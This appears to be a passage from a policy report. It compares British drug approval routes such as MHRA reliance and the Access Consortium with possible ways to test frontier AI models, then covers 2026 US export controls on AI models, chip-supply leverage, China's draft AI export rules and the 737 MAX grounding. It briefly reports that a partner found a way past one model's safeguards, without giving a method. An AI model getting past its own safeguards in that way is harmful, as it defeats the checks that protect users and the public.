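A company must get a marketing authorisation for each medicine before selling it. In its application it describes how it makes the drug and supplies the results of laboratory work, animal studies and clinical trials. The regulator's scientists study the data, send questions and can inspect the factories. The company has to show that the drug works, that its benefits outweigh its risks and that every batch will meet the same standard. If the evidence leaves these points in doubt, the drug stays off the market, and the regulator does not have to prove harm. AI developers in Britain do not have to make a comparable case before releasing a model.

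Selling an unauthorised medicine in Britain is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The MHRA says that in the year to March 2026 it removed nearly 28 million unauthorised doses from circulation and shut the country's first known illegal factory for weight-loss injections.

### From one European approval to a British one

When Britain was in the EU, a company with an innovative drug usually made one application to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose experts included British assessors. If the EMA recommended approval, the European Commission issued a licence for the whole EU.

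*How do we avoid disaster when exiting the European Medicines Agency?*, a 2017 article, said that after leaving, Britain could either duplicate the EMA's work, at great cost to companies and the regulator, or adopt the EMA's decisions without having a say in them. *Evaluating the impact of Brexit on the pharmaceutical industry* reports that Michael Rawlins, then the MHRA's chair, feared that Britain, with 3% of the world market, would be "at the back of the queue". It also quotes a drug company executive who expected British patients to get some medicines 12 to 24 months later than they would have inside the EU.

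The MHRA became fully independent in January 2021, although EU approvals continued to cover Northern Ireland until 2025. It kept a temporary shortcut for drugs that the EU had already approved, then extended it by a year so that companies would not "deprioritize" British applications, as Citeline's *UK Avoids 'Cliff Edge' By Extending EU Drug Approval Reliance Procedure* reported.

### How much later new drugs reach Britain

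Hofer, Criscuolo and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory policy and pharmaceutical innovation in the United Kingdom after Brexit*, put Britain's share of the world drug market at 2.4%, similar to Britain's estimated share of Anthropic's revenue. They followed 97 new medicines that regulators in Britain, the EU, the United States or Switzerland approved in 2021, and measured how long each regulator took to approve a drug after the first of the four had approved it. They counted drugs still waiting on 1 August 2022 as approved that day, so the true lags for those drugs were longer.

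*The Impact of Brexit on Pharmaceutical Regulation and Approval in the UK* (Jallow, O'Neill and colleagues, presented in November 2026) compared the same four regulators from 2021 to 2024. IQVIA's *Regulatory approval assessments in the EU and comparator countries* (2026) counts approvals over five years but does not measure lags.

| | Britain | EU | United States | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
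| New drugs approved in 2021 (Hofer and colleagues) | 35 | 40 | 52 | 35 |
| Median lag, days | 348 | 320.5 | not given | 438 |
| New drugs approved 2021–24 (Jallow and colleagues) | 99 | 127 | 219 | 124 |
| Lag, months | 7.9 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 11.4 |
| New drugs approved 2021–25 (IQVIA) | 188 | 231 | 253 | 178 |

IQVIA and Jallow's team evidently count new drugs differently, but both put Britain's total at about four fifths of the EU's. Jallow's team also compared how British and EU lags changed after Brexit, using the method economists applied to Italy's ChatGPT ban. They estimated that British approval times were 114% longer than the EU's after Brexit. This gap is bigger than the one in the table, probably because the model measures proportional changes, so a lag that grows from one month to two counts as much as one that grows from ten to twenty.

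Of the drugs that the European Commission authorised between December 2022 and December 2023, Britain approved 4 sooner and 56 later, and had still not approved 8 by March 2024, according to the Nuffield Trust's *The future for health after Brexit*.

Drug companies have therefore launched some drugs late in Britain and others not at all, but they have not abandoned the market. This only partly supports Jonathan Reynolds's fear of losing access to frontier models. But a delay would matter more for AI. On Jallow's figures, Britain approves new drugs about six months after the United States. That delay is short for a drug that doctors may prescribe for decades, but if a developer releases two major models a year, as the earlier example assumed, British customers would get each model at about the time Americans get the next one.

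### Late applications, slow reviews and disputes over price

A drug can reach a market late because the company applied late or because the regulator reviewed it slowly. Papanicolas and colleagues, in *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays*, measured both delays for 241 drugs that the United States or the EU approved from 2014 to 2018, tracking applications in five markets until the end of 2022. The median review took between 9.2 and 14.1 months, depending on the regulator. The wait before companies applied varied much more. The median delay after the first application anywhere was zero in the United States, 0.6 months in the EU, 7.9 in Canada, 9.6 in Japan and 18.5 in Australia, according to a summary by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Companies never applied to Australia first, and had not applied there at all for 37% of the drugs.

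Companies tended to apply earlier in larger markets, by about two months for each 2.7-fold increase in market size. Britain's drug market is about a ninth the size of the EU's, so on that pattern companies would apply in Britain about four months later than in the EU. This estimate is rough, because Papanicolas and colleagues counted Britain as part of the EU, lacked about half of the Australian application dates, and did not show that market size caused the delays.

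Small markets were more likely to miss drugs with less therapeutic value. Companies applied to Canada for 94% of drugs with moderate or high therapeutic value, but for only 63% of the rest. For Australia the shares were 87% and 54%. The number of missing drugs therefore overstates the harm to patients. Hofer and colleagues' findings for Britain are less reassuring. Of five drugs that the EU approved in 2021 and Britain did not approve that year, they classed four as highly innovative, all for rare diseases. But they were judging novelty, and a novel drug may not bring a large benefit. Experts and patients doubted the long-term value of one of the four, a treatment for a form of dwarfism.

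The MHRA also caused some of the delay. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA approvals miss targets by more than 100 days, data show* reported on its backlog in 2024. The regulator has since increased its staff from 1,416 in 2024 to 1,693 in 2026, and it now meets its targets for nearly all applications. But in the year to March 2026 it approved only 39 new medicines, down from 54 the year before. The number varies from year to year, but even when the MHRA works on time, it has to wait for companies to apply.

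Disputes over price are a separate problem. A licence allows a company to sell a drug, but the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether it is good enough value for the health service in England. *Are NHS patients keeping up with European neighbours*, by the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug industry's trade association, reports that this decision comes on average 332 days after the licence. In the ABPI's *A year of uncertainty*, companies named 46 medicines whose British launches had suffered since January 2024. They had delayed 18, sold 17 only to private patients and not launched 7, and the outcome for the other 4 was uncertain. The ABPI campaigns for higher prices, so it has an interest in these numbers.

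Price can also affect approval statistics, because a company that expects a poor price may not apply for a licence. Hofer and colleagues cite a company that told the Financial Times it would not seek British approval because it thought the health service would not pay. A low price in Britain can also reduce a company's revenue abroad, because some governments base their prices on what other countries pay. This corresponds to the cost of precedent in the developer's inequality. AI developers set their own prices and don't negotiate with a body like NICE, so this part of the delay would probably not arise with a test for AI models.

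### The International Recognition Procedure

In January 2024 Britain expanded its faster route for medicines approved in Europe into the International Recognition Procedure. The MHRA now also accepts approvals from Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States as a starting point. It still makes its own assessment and can refuse approval, so the procedure is a form of reliance rather than the mutual recognition that many countries use for vehicles.

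A company chooses one foreign approval to support its application. Under the September 2025 rules in MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure*, the drug then takes one of two routes:

- **Route A, 60 days.** The foreign regulator approved the drug within the past two years, the company makes it in the same way, and none of the conditions for Route B applies.
- **Route B, 110 days.** The foreign approval is up to ten years old, or the drug needs more scrutiny. For example, it may be the first of its kind, have only conditional approval, be a gene therapy, or rest on a main trial with no comparison group. The MHRA can pause the clock once, for up to 60 days, while the company answers questions.

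If serious objections remain at the end of Route B, the application moves to the 210-day timetable for a full national review.

The company must send the foreign regulator's complete assessment, unredacted except for personal information, and list every scientific or technical difference between its foreign and British applications. It must also disclose whether any of the other accepted regulators has refused the drug. The MHRA checks that the drug has the same ingredients and form as the one approved abroad, and looks at risks specific to Britain. It does not accept a foreign approval that relied on another regulator's. Without that rule, one country after another could approve a drug based on a single assessment that nobody had checked.

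*A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure*, by Wang, Zhang and Uddin, reports that the MHRA had decided 456 applications by May 2025, including 25 for new active substances. The 14 new substances on Route B took 184 days on average, well over the official 110, perhaps partly because of pauses. Eleven relied on an EU approval, so Britain approved them after the EU did. The other three relied on American or Canadian approvals, and Britain approved them before the EU did. A country that relies on another regulator's approval therefore can't approve a medicine before that regulator, though it can still approve it before others do.

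The procedure has since become more punctual. In September 2026 the median was 60 days on Route A and 109 on Route B, according to the MHRA (2026). A full national review of a new substance took a median of 86 days that month, less than Route B. The median had been 162 days between April and June, according to the MHRA's *Quarter 1 2026-27* (2026), so the September figure may reflect a few quick cases. Still, a regulator with enough staff does not always save time by relying on other regulators' decisions.

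### Joint review with countries of similar size

In October 2020 Britain also joined a group of regulators with the same problem, now called the Access Consortium, which Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland formed in 2007. A company applies to two or more of them at once, and the regulators divide the review. One might examine how the company makes the drug, another the animal studies and a third the clinical trials. They check each other's reports and usually send the company one combined list of questions. Each country then decides for itself, and a refusal by one does not bind the others, according to the Access Consortium's *New Active Substance Work Sharing Initiative (NASWSI) Overview*.

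Swiss figures suggest that joint review gets companies to apply earlier. *Benchmarking 2025* (2026), by the Swiss regulator Swissmedic and industry associations, compares new drugs approved in Switzerland in 2025 with the same drugs in the EU.

| Median, in days | Company applied after applying in the EU | Swiss review | Approved after the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All routes | 362 | 392 | 212 |
| Access joint review | 66 | 395 | 17 |
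| Reliance on another regulator | 610 | 307 | 511 |

Reliance had the shortest reviews, but drugs approved that way arrived far later. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a company can't use reliance until a foreign regulator has approved the drug. Companies also choose the route, and may use joint review for drugs they already planned to launch early. The comparisons with the EU cover only eight drugs under joint review and nine under reliance.

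British evidence is also limited. Gassanova, Leong and Macaulay (2025), in *Global Collaboration Post-Brexit*, found that Britain approved 21 drugs through international reviews an average of 54 days before the EU did. But only four of them had gone through Access, and the other 17 had gone through Project Orbis, which the American regulator leads for cancer drugs.

Many companies stay out of Access. By June 2023 it had approved just 25 applications for new drugs. *Industry Perceptions and Experiences with the Access Consortium* (Geraci, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analyses a survey of 108 national branches of drug companies, 67 of which had never taken part. Among these non-participants, 39% worried that the regulators would reach different decisions, 37% thought the process was too complicated, and 22% thought it was slower than a national review. The branches that had taken part were mostly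 positive, and 61% of them said the review had been shorter.

### Three ways to approve an AI model

A country that wants to test AI models has the same options. A full national test lets it use its own standards and act before anyone else. Britain authorised the Pfizer covid vaccine 19 days before the EU in December 2020, using emergency powers that EU countries also had but chose not to use. Britain has the skills for a national test at AISI, but few other mid-sized economies do. If five countries each tested two models a year at $10 million a test, as in the earlier example, a developer would pay $100 million a year for five sets of largely the same tests.

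Relying on another regulator's approval would cost the developer and the country far less. But the MHRA's shortest timetable is 60 days, a third of the time between one major model and the next, so a recognition procedure for AI would have to take only days. It could still sort applications as the MHRA does, with a quick check for a small update to a model that a trusted body has tested and a longer one for a model with new abilities. The country would also miss whatever the other regulator missed, unless it kept enough experts to notice.

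In a shared review, Britain might test for hacking abilities while Canada tested for biological ones and Australia tried to defeat the safeguards. The developer would answer one set of questions, and each government would still make its own decision. If the shared work cost no more than a single full test, the bill for two models would fall from $100 million to $20 million. Judging by the Swiss figures, sharing might also reduce the wait, because testing could begin before another country had reached a decision. The countries would need to agree on how to protect the developer's secrets, and companies would also worry about conflicting decisions, a concern that keeps some of them out of Access.

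### Where medicines are a poor guide to AI

A drug keeps the same ingredients after approval, so regulators in two countries can easily tell whether they are assessing the same product. In September 2026 the MHRA took a median of 62 days to approve a major change to a licensed medicine. An AI developer may change its product several times in that period. One solution is to approve a plan of future changes in advance, including how the company will test each one. The MHRA and its American and Canadian counterparts published principles for doing this with AI medical devices in 2023. Such a plan works for a device with a narrow purpose, but it is harder to write for a general-purpose model whose developer doesn't know what the next round of training will produce.

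Testers also have no agreed measure of an AI model's safety. A drug trial takes patients with a stated disease and compares those who take the drug with similar patients who do not. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate is very probably below one in 1,000. The same inference fails for a model under attack, because attackers search for ways past its safeguards. After 3,000 failed attempts, someone may find a trick that works every time and publish it. Drug regulators also share a standard format for applications, so one regulator can read a file submitted to another. AI has no equivalent, although the EU's model report could become one.

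No regulator yet issues a safety approval for frontier models that other regulators could adopt, and this is the main obstacle to reliance. China's approvals mainly cover other risks, and the American government reviews some models before release without licensing them. For now, a country could rely on another's evidence but would have to decide for itself whether a model is safe.

Countries can already share approvals of narrower AI products. Britain accepts EU approvals of medical devices, including those that use AI, but had planned to stop in 2030. Nuffield Trust's *Health in the UK after Brexit* (2025) warned that companies would then have to pay for a second approval or leave the British market. The MHRA has since consulted on accepting the EU's approvals indefinitely.

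## United States export controls on AI models in 2026

In 2026 British access to the best AI models came to depend on the US government as well as on the companies. In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide for 18 days. In September it reportedly asked two developers to keep new models from Britain's AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Both times, the stated reasons concerned cybersecurity, not any foreign safety law. Such controls can undo an agreement between a mid-sized economy and a developer. However, some mid-sized economies make things that AI developers need, and could restrict their own exports of them.

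### How an export control works

An export control forbids a company to send certain things abroad without a licence from its own government. Whether an American company needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists controlled goods, software and technology, and the countries for which each needs a licence. It can also require a licence for exports to particular foreign companies, as it did with Huawei, or restrict exports for a particular use, such as military intelligence.

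Sharing controlled technology inside the United States can also count as an export. If an engineer in California shows it to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen without permanent residence, American law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally changes its controls by publishing a rule. To act faster, it can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department does not publish these letters and has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia received one as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

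An export control is the mirror image of a market-access condition.

| | Market-access condition | Export control |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms | The buyer's government | The seller's government |
| Why the seller obeys | It wants customers in that country | Its offices, staff and assets are in that country |
| How the seller can escape | Leave the market | Move abroad or win in court |
| Which customers lose if sales stop | Those in the country that made the rule | Mainly those in other countries |
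| What weakens the rule | A small market | Rival suppliers abroad |

Anthropic could give up its British customers and survive, but it can hardly leave the United States, where it has its headquarters and earns most of its revenue.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes it as a general-use version of the same class of model as the restricted Mythos.

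At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Older Claude models stayed available.

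Anthropic shut out Americans too because it could not separate them from foreigners at short notice. Internet and billing addresses do not reveal citizenship. The directive required Anthropic to cut off a Canadian working in Chicago but allowed an American working in London to keep access.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards. He said this method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power.

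Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow trick. It said the model had found a few minor software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any trick. Anthropic added that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein, a law professor, still found the facts unclear.

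The US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. Anthropic said that none of them had found a way to broadly defeat the safeguards, but the model still did not stay on sale. Passing a British safety test would likewise not guarantee that British customers could keep using a model.

On 26 June Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export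 control directive to suspend access*, and access returned on 1 July.

By a rough estimate, this pressure is much stronger than any Britain could apply. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day that quarter. If a tenth of that revenue went to rivals during the 18 days, and half of the lost revenue would have been profit, the directive cost the company about $115 million. On the earlier assumptions, British tests and a delay limited to Britain would take three to four years to cost as much.

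### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing one unnamed source, that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its upcoming model first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

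OpenAI confirmed the request the next day. It released GPT-5.6 to a small group whose names it had shared with the government, but objected to making this the standard long-term way to release models, according to RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

Customers everywhere therefore waited about two weeks for GPT-5.6 at the request of one government. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models.

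### The legal basis

The directive rested on two legal grounds, according to the American law firm Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for that worry, but finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner in every country.

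It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The weights are the part of a model that is easiest to classify as controlled technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer in London sends a question. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

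Rozenshtein offers the government a narrower argument. American rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might count. That would support blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Merely making dangerous answers possible also may not count as releasing technology, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Commerce could have put the models on its control list instead, but the Trump administration had abandoned the Biden-era rule that would have listed model weights.

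Anthropic disagreed with the directive but complied within hours. A company that deliberately breaks American export law risks criminal prosecution, so it is dangerous to ignore a directive and contest it later. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but the Commerce Department withdrew the directive before any court had settled the main questions. Other developers therefore still don't know whether they could successfully resist a similar one.

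### Whether this amounts to licensing

In October, Adam Conner called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare (Conner, 2026). He had made the full argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where he works. He concedes that no single step created a licence, but argues that the government had decided which standards a model must meet, who could have it early and when the public could get it. In his account, the action against Anthropic also served as an implicit threat to any company that refused a request.

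In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing two unnamed people, that officials were choosing which organisations could use new models. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an official as saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

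The denial is correct about the order's text, and nobody has published a formal refusal to allow a model's sale. But OpenAI scaled back its launch at the government's request and waited for a signal before expanding it. In practice this resembles China's filing procedure, except that Chinese companies have a published standard to work towards.

### The September request about AISI

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026)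 reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. The stated aim was to secure American computer systems before partners received the models.

Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the government to widen access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

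The senior official told Politico that conducting an American review first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". But AISI had worked on Fable 5 in the weeks before its June launch, so either the policy was newer than the official implied or the government had previously applied it less strictly.

The request lasted 17 days, counting from Politico's report to The Telegraph's report on 11 October that the administration had dropped it. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), another Reuters story, relies entirely on The Telegraph for news of the reversal and says that Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, repeats The Telegraph's account that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the change. Neither government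 has published the request or its withdrawal, so the public cannot tell what, if anything, Britain offered in return.

A compulsory British test would have made the dispute worse for British customers. Because AISI's tests are voluntary, a developer can comply with the American request, skip the British test and still sell in Britain. If the law had required the test, the same request would have kept the model off the British market.

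If the request lasted only a short time, AISI would start its test after the American review rather than during it, and British customers would get the model a few weeks after Americans. Britain would lose the model if the request were indefinite, as Jonathan Reynolds fears. Parliament could reduce this risk by letting the regulator accept other evidence, such as the American results, when a home government forbids access. But a developer that disliked the British test would then have a reason to ask Washington to forbid access.

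### The American review

American officials began testing AI models in 2024 under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By May 2026 they had similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The June executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a further procedure:

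1. Officials develop classified tests of how well a model can attack and defend computer systems.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases a covered model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and officials choose those partners together, with a preference for protecting critical infrastructure.

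Only hacking ability determines whether the review covers a model, so one that is very good at helping with biological weapons could still go unreviewed. A country that relied on the review would need another source of evidence about the danger of biological weapons.

The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. The framework covers closed models but not open-weight ones, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), which cites Axios. The campaign group Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the text (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Conner, in his October article, listed as an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

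### What happens when a review runs late

Officials and companies had argued over the length of the review. A draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. On the earlier assumptions, each day that a launch is delayed worldwide costs Anthropic about $9 million in profit. If a launch had to wait for the whole review, 90 days would cost about $840 million per model, 30 days $280 million and 14 days $130 million.

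A deadline protects developers from endless delay, but it also lets a model go on sale before testing is finished if the testers run late. They may be late because they are short of staff, because two companies submit models in the same week, or because the access a developer provides does not work properly for the first ten days. If the model can go on sale on day 31 regardless, answering the testers slowly helps the developer avoid scrutiny.

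If a model must stay off the market until officials finish testing it, an understaffed agency can block it without finding anything wrong. Legislators can reduce this problem by starting the time limit for testing only when testers have working access to the model, and by pausing it while they wait for the developer's answers, as the MHRA does with medicines. They can also allow one extension if the testers explain in writing what they still need to check.

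Three of the proposals before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None had become law by 4 December.

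Other bills deal mainly with information. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* proposes turning state rules such as California's into federal law, stopping states from adding to them, and strengthening the federal testing centre, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. Both companies would evidently accept some federal control in exchange for predictable rules.

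An approval law like Schiff's would help mid-sized economies that want to rely on foreign approvals, because it would produce a formal decision that other regulators could adopt. It would also make it harder for an American official to call a similar British or Korean test unreasonable.

### Why export controls leak

An export control achieves little if customers can buy the same product from another country. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research lost business, but Chinese factories could still buy many machines from ASML in the Netherlands and from Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan. The United States needed both governments to join, and they agreed in early 2023. Japan's rules took effect that July and the main Dutch ones in September.

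Chinese chipmakers used the interval to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, partly because ASML was filling older orders.

Buyers can get around controls on AI models in the same way. When the United States withheld Fable 5, foreign customers could turn to older American models or to Chinese ones, and in July Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. RANE, a risk analysis firm, warned that American restrictions could help Chinese developers win sales abroad. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after a company has published a model's weights, but only if they target points where the model's users depend on something scarce.

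Washington is also limited in how long it can withhold a model from an ally, because customers can switch to other suppliers. Most would wait a few weeks, but over a year many would rebuild their software around another supplier's model, and some would not come back. The US government had reason to settle with Anthropic quickly, since a long ban could damage foreign confidence in all American AI.

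### What a scarce input gives a mid-sized economy

The chip controls also show that a country can have leverage over AI without a frontier developer. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies dominate the supply of several chipmaking chemicals. In principle, any of these governments could tie export licences to safety, for instance by requiring that chips made with these exports go only to data centres whose owners accept independent tests.

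This kind of leverage does not depend on how many people in the country subscribe to Claude. A condition of sale cannot cover models that a developer uses only internally, but this leverage could affect them because they need chips too.

But the pressure reaches the developer slowly and indirectly. ASML sells to chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC, which supplies Nvidia, which supplies the cloud companies that rent computing power to Anthropic. If the Dutch government held back new machines, existing factories would keep working, and developers might notice only a year or more later. Withholding memory chips would affect developers sooner, because every new AI chip needs memory. In both cases the shortage would hurt companies that accept safety tests as well as those that refuse them, unless officials could trace where each chip ended up.

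The exporting country also hurts its own industry. Suppose that carrying out the threat would cost South Korea $5 billion, and the safety test it wants would prevent $500 million of harm a year, as in the earlier example. Over a single year, the threat is worth making only if the chance of having to carry it out is below 10%. A developer that can do this calculation may decide to wait.

Customers may also switch to other suppliers permanently. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export rules on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers kept producing, but South Korea invested heavily in its own suppliers and bought more from other countries. By the time Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, its companies had lost some of their South Korean business.

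Larger countries can retaliate when a mid-sized economy restricts exports of a scarce input. Days after the Dutch government published its rules on chip machines in June 2023, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, would require licences. The United States can respond more directly, because ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources made in San Diego. In December 2024 it extended its controls to South Korean high-bandwidth memory bound for China, on the ground that manufacturers used American technology to make it. The same kind of rule cut off Huawei's chip supply in 2020 and led to its ban from British 5G networks. A mid-sized economy can therefore restrict a scarce input most easily when Washington agrees, and would find it hardest to do so against an American developer.

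### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps and APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and offers simpler licensing for future open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

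The American directive cut off people who were using a model on Anthropic's servers. The Chinese draft would let foreigners keep using Chinese models remotely but could stop a company from installing a restricted model in a foreign data centre. The Chinese rules would suit a British hospital poorly, since it might accept a Chinese model on its own computers but would hesitate to send patients' records to a server in China.

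Kimi K3 should remain available as a fallback if the US government withholds American models again, because published technology is exempt. Access to its successors is less certain, because Chinese officials could refuse to license the next release. The simplified procedure suggests that they want open models to keep spreading, which gives Chinese companies users abroad. But if those models become as good at hacking as Mythos, the Chinese government will have the same reason as the American government to withhold the best of them from other countries.

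## Countries acting together: aircraft, vehicles and proposals for AI

In March 2019 dozens of countries stopped the Boeing 737 MAX from flying while American officials still called it safe, and the United States followed within days. A 1958 UN agreement, which the United States never joined, lets carmakers sell in some 60 countries with one country's approval. Frontier AI has no similar arrangement, only a network of testing institutes and several proposals. Five mid-sized economies acting together would matter far more to a developer than Britain alone, but each would have a strong incentive to leave the group during a dispute.

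### How regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX

A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. Investigators later found that in both aircraft the flight-control program MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of wrong readings from a single sensor. In the first days after the second crash, regulators knew little more than that a new type of aircraft had crashed twice in five months, each time minutes after take-off.

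| March 2019 | Regulators that stopped flights | Position of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
|---|---|---|
| 11th | China, Indonesia | Told other regulators that the aircraft was airworthy |
| 12th | Singapore, Australia, Britain, the EU, India and others | Saw "no basis" for grounding it |
| 13th | Canada, then the United States | Reversed its position that afternoon |

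Canada's transport minister cited satellite data showing that the two flights had climbed and dropped in similar ways. The FAA cited similar data, and evidence from the wreckage, a few hours later.

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, then set its own conditions for the aircraft's return. EASA would approve Boeing's design changes itself rather than leave this to the FAA, and would review the design more broadly. Both accidents had to be understood well enough, and pilots had to be adequately trained. The FAA cleared the aircraft on 18 November 2020, and EASA did so ten weeks later. The European rules let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and temporarily barred autopilot use in some high-precision landings. Boeing also agreed to do more work on protecting the aircraft against sensor failures. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January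 2023.

No treaty required these regulators to act together. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention each country controls its own airspace, so each could ground the aircraft within hours using powers it already had. The bans were easy to enforce because an airliner is visible on radar and has to land at an airport. Each ban also made the aircraft less useful to airlines elsewhere. On 12 March, for example, Turkish Airlines flights to Britain turned back.

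Regulators also risked little by grounding the 737 MAX. It made up less than 2% of the world's airliners, and airlines could put older aircraft on many of its routes. Boeing could not retaliate by leaving their markets, since foreign airlines had ordered thousands of its aircraft. China, the first country to act, operated about a quarter of the 737 MAX fleet. Once China had grounded the aircraft, an official elsewhere who let it keep flying risked being blamed for a third crash.

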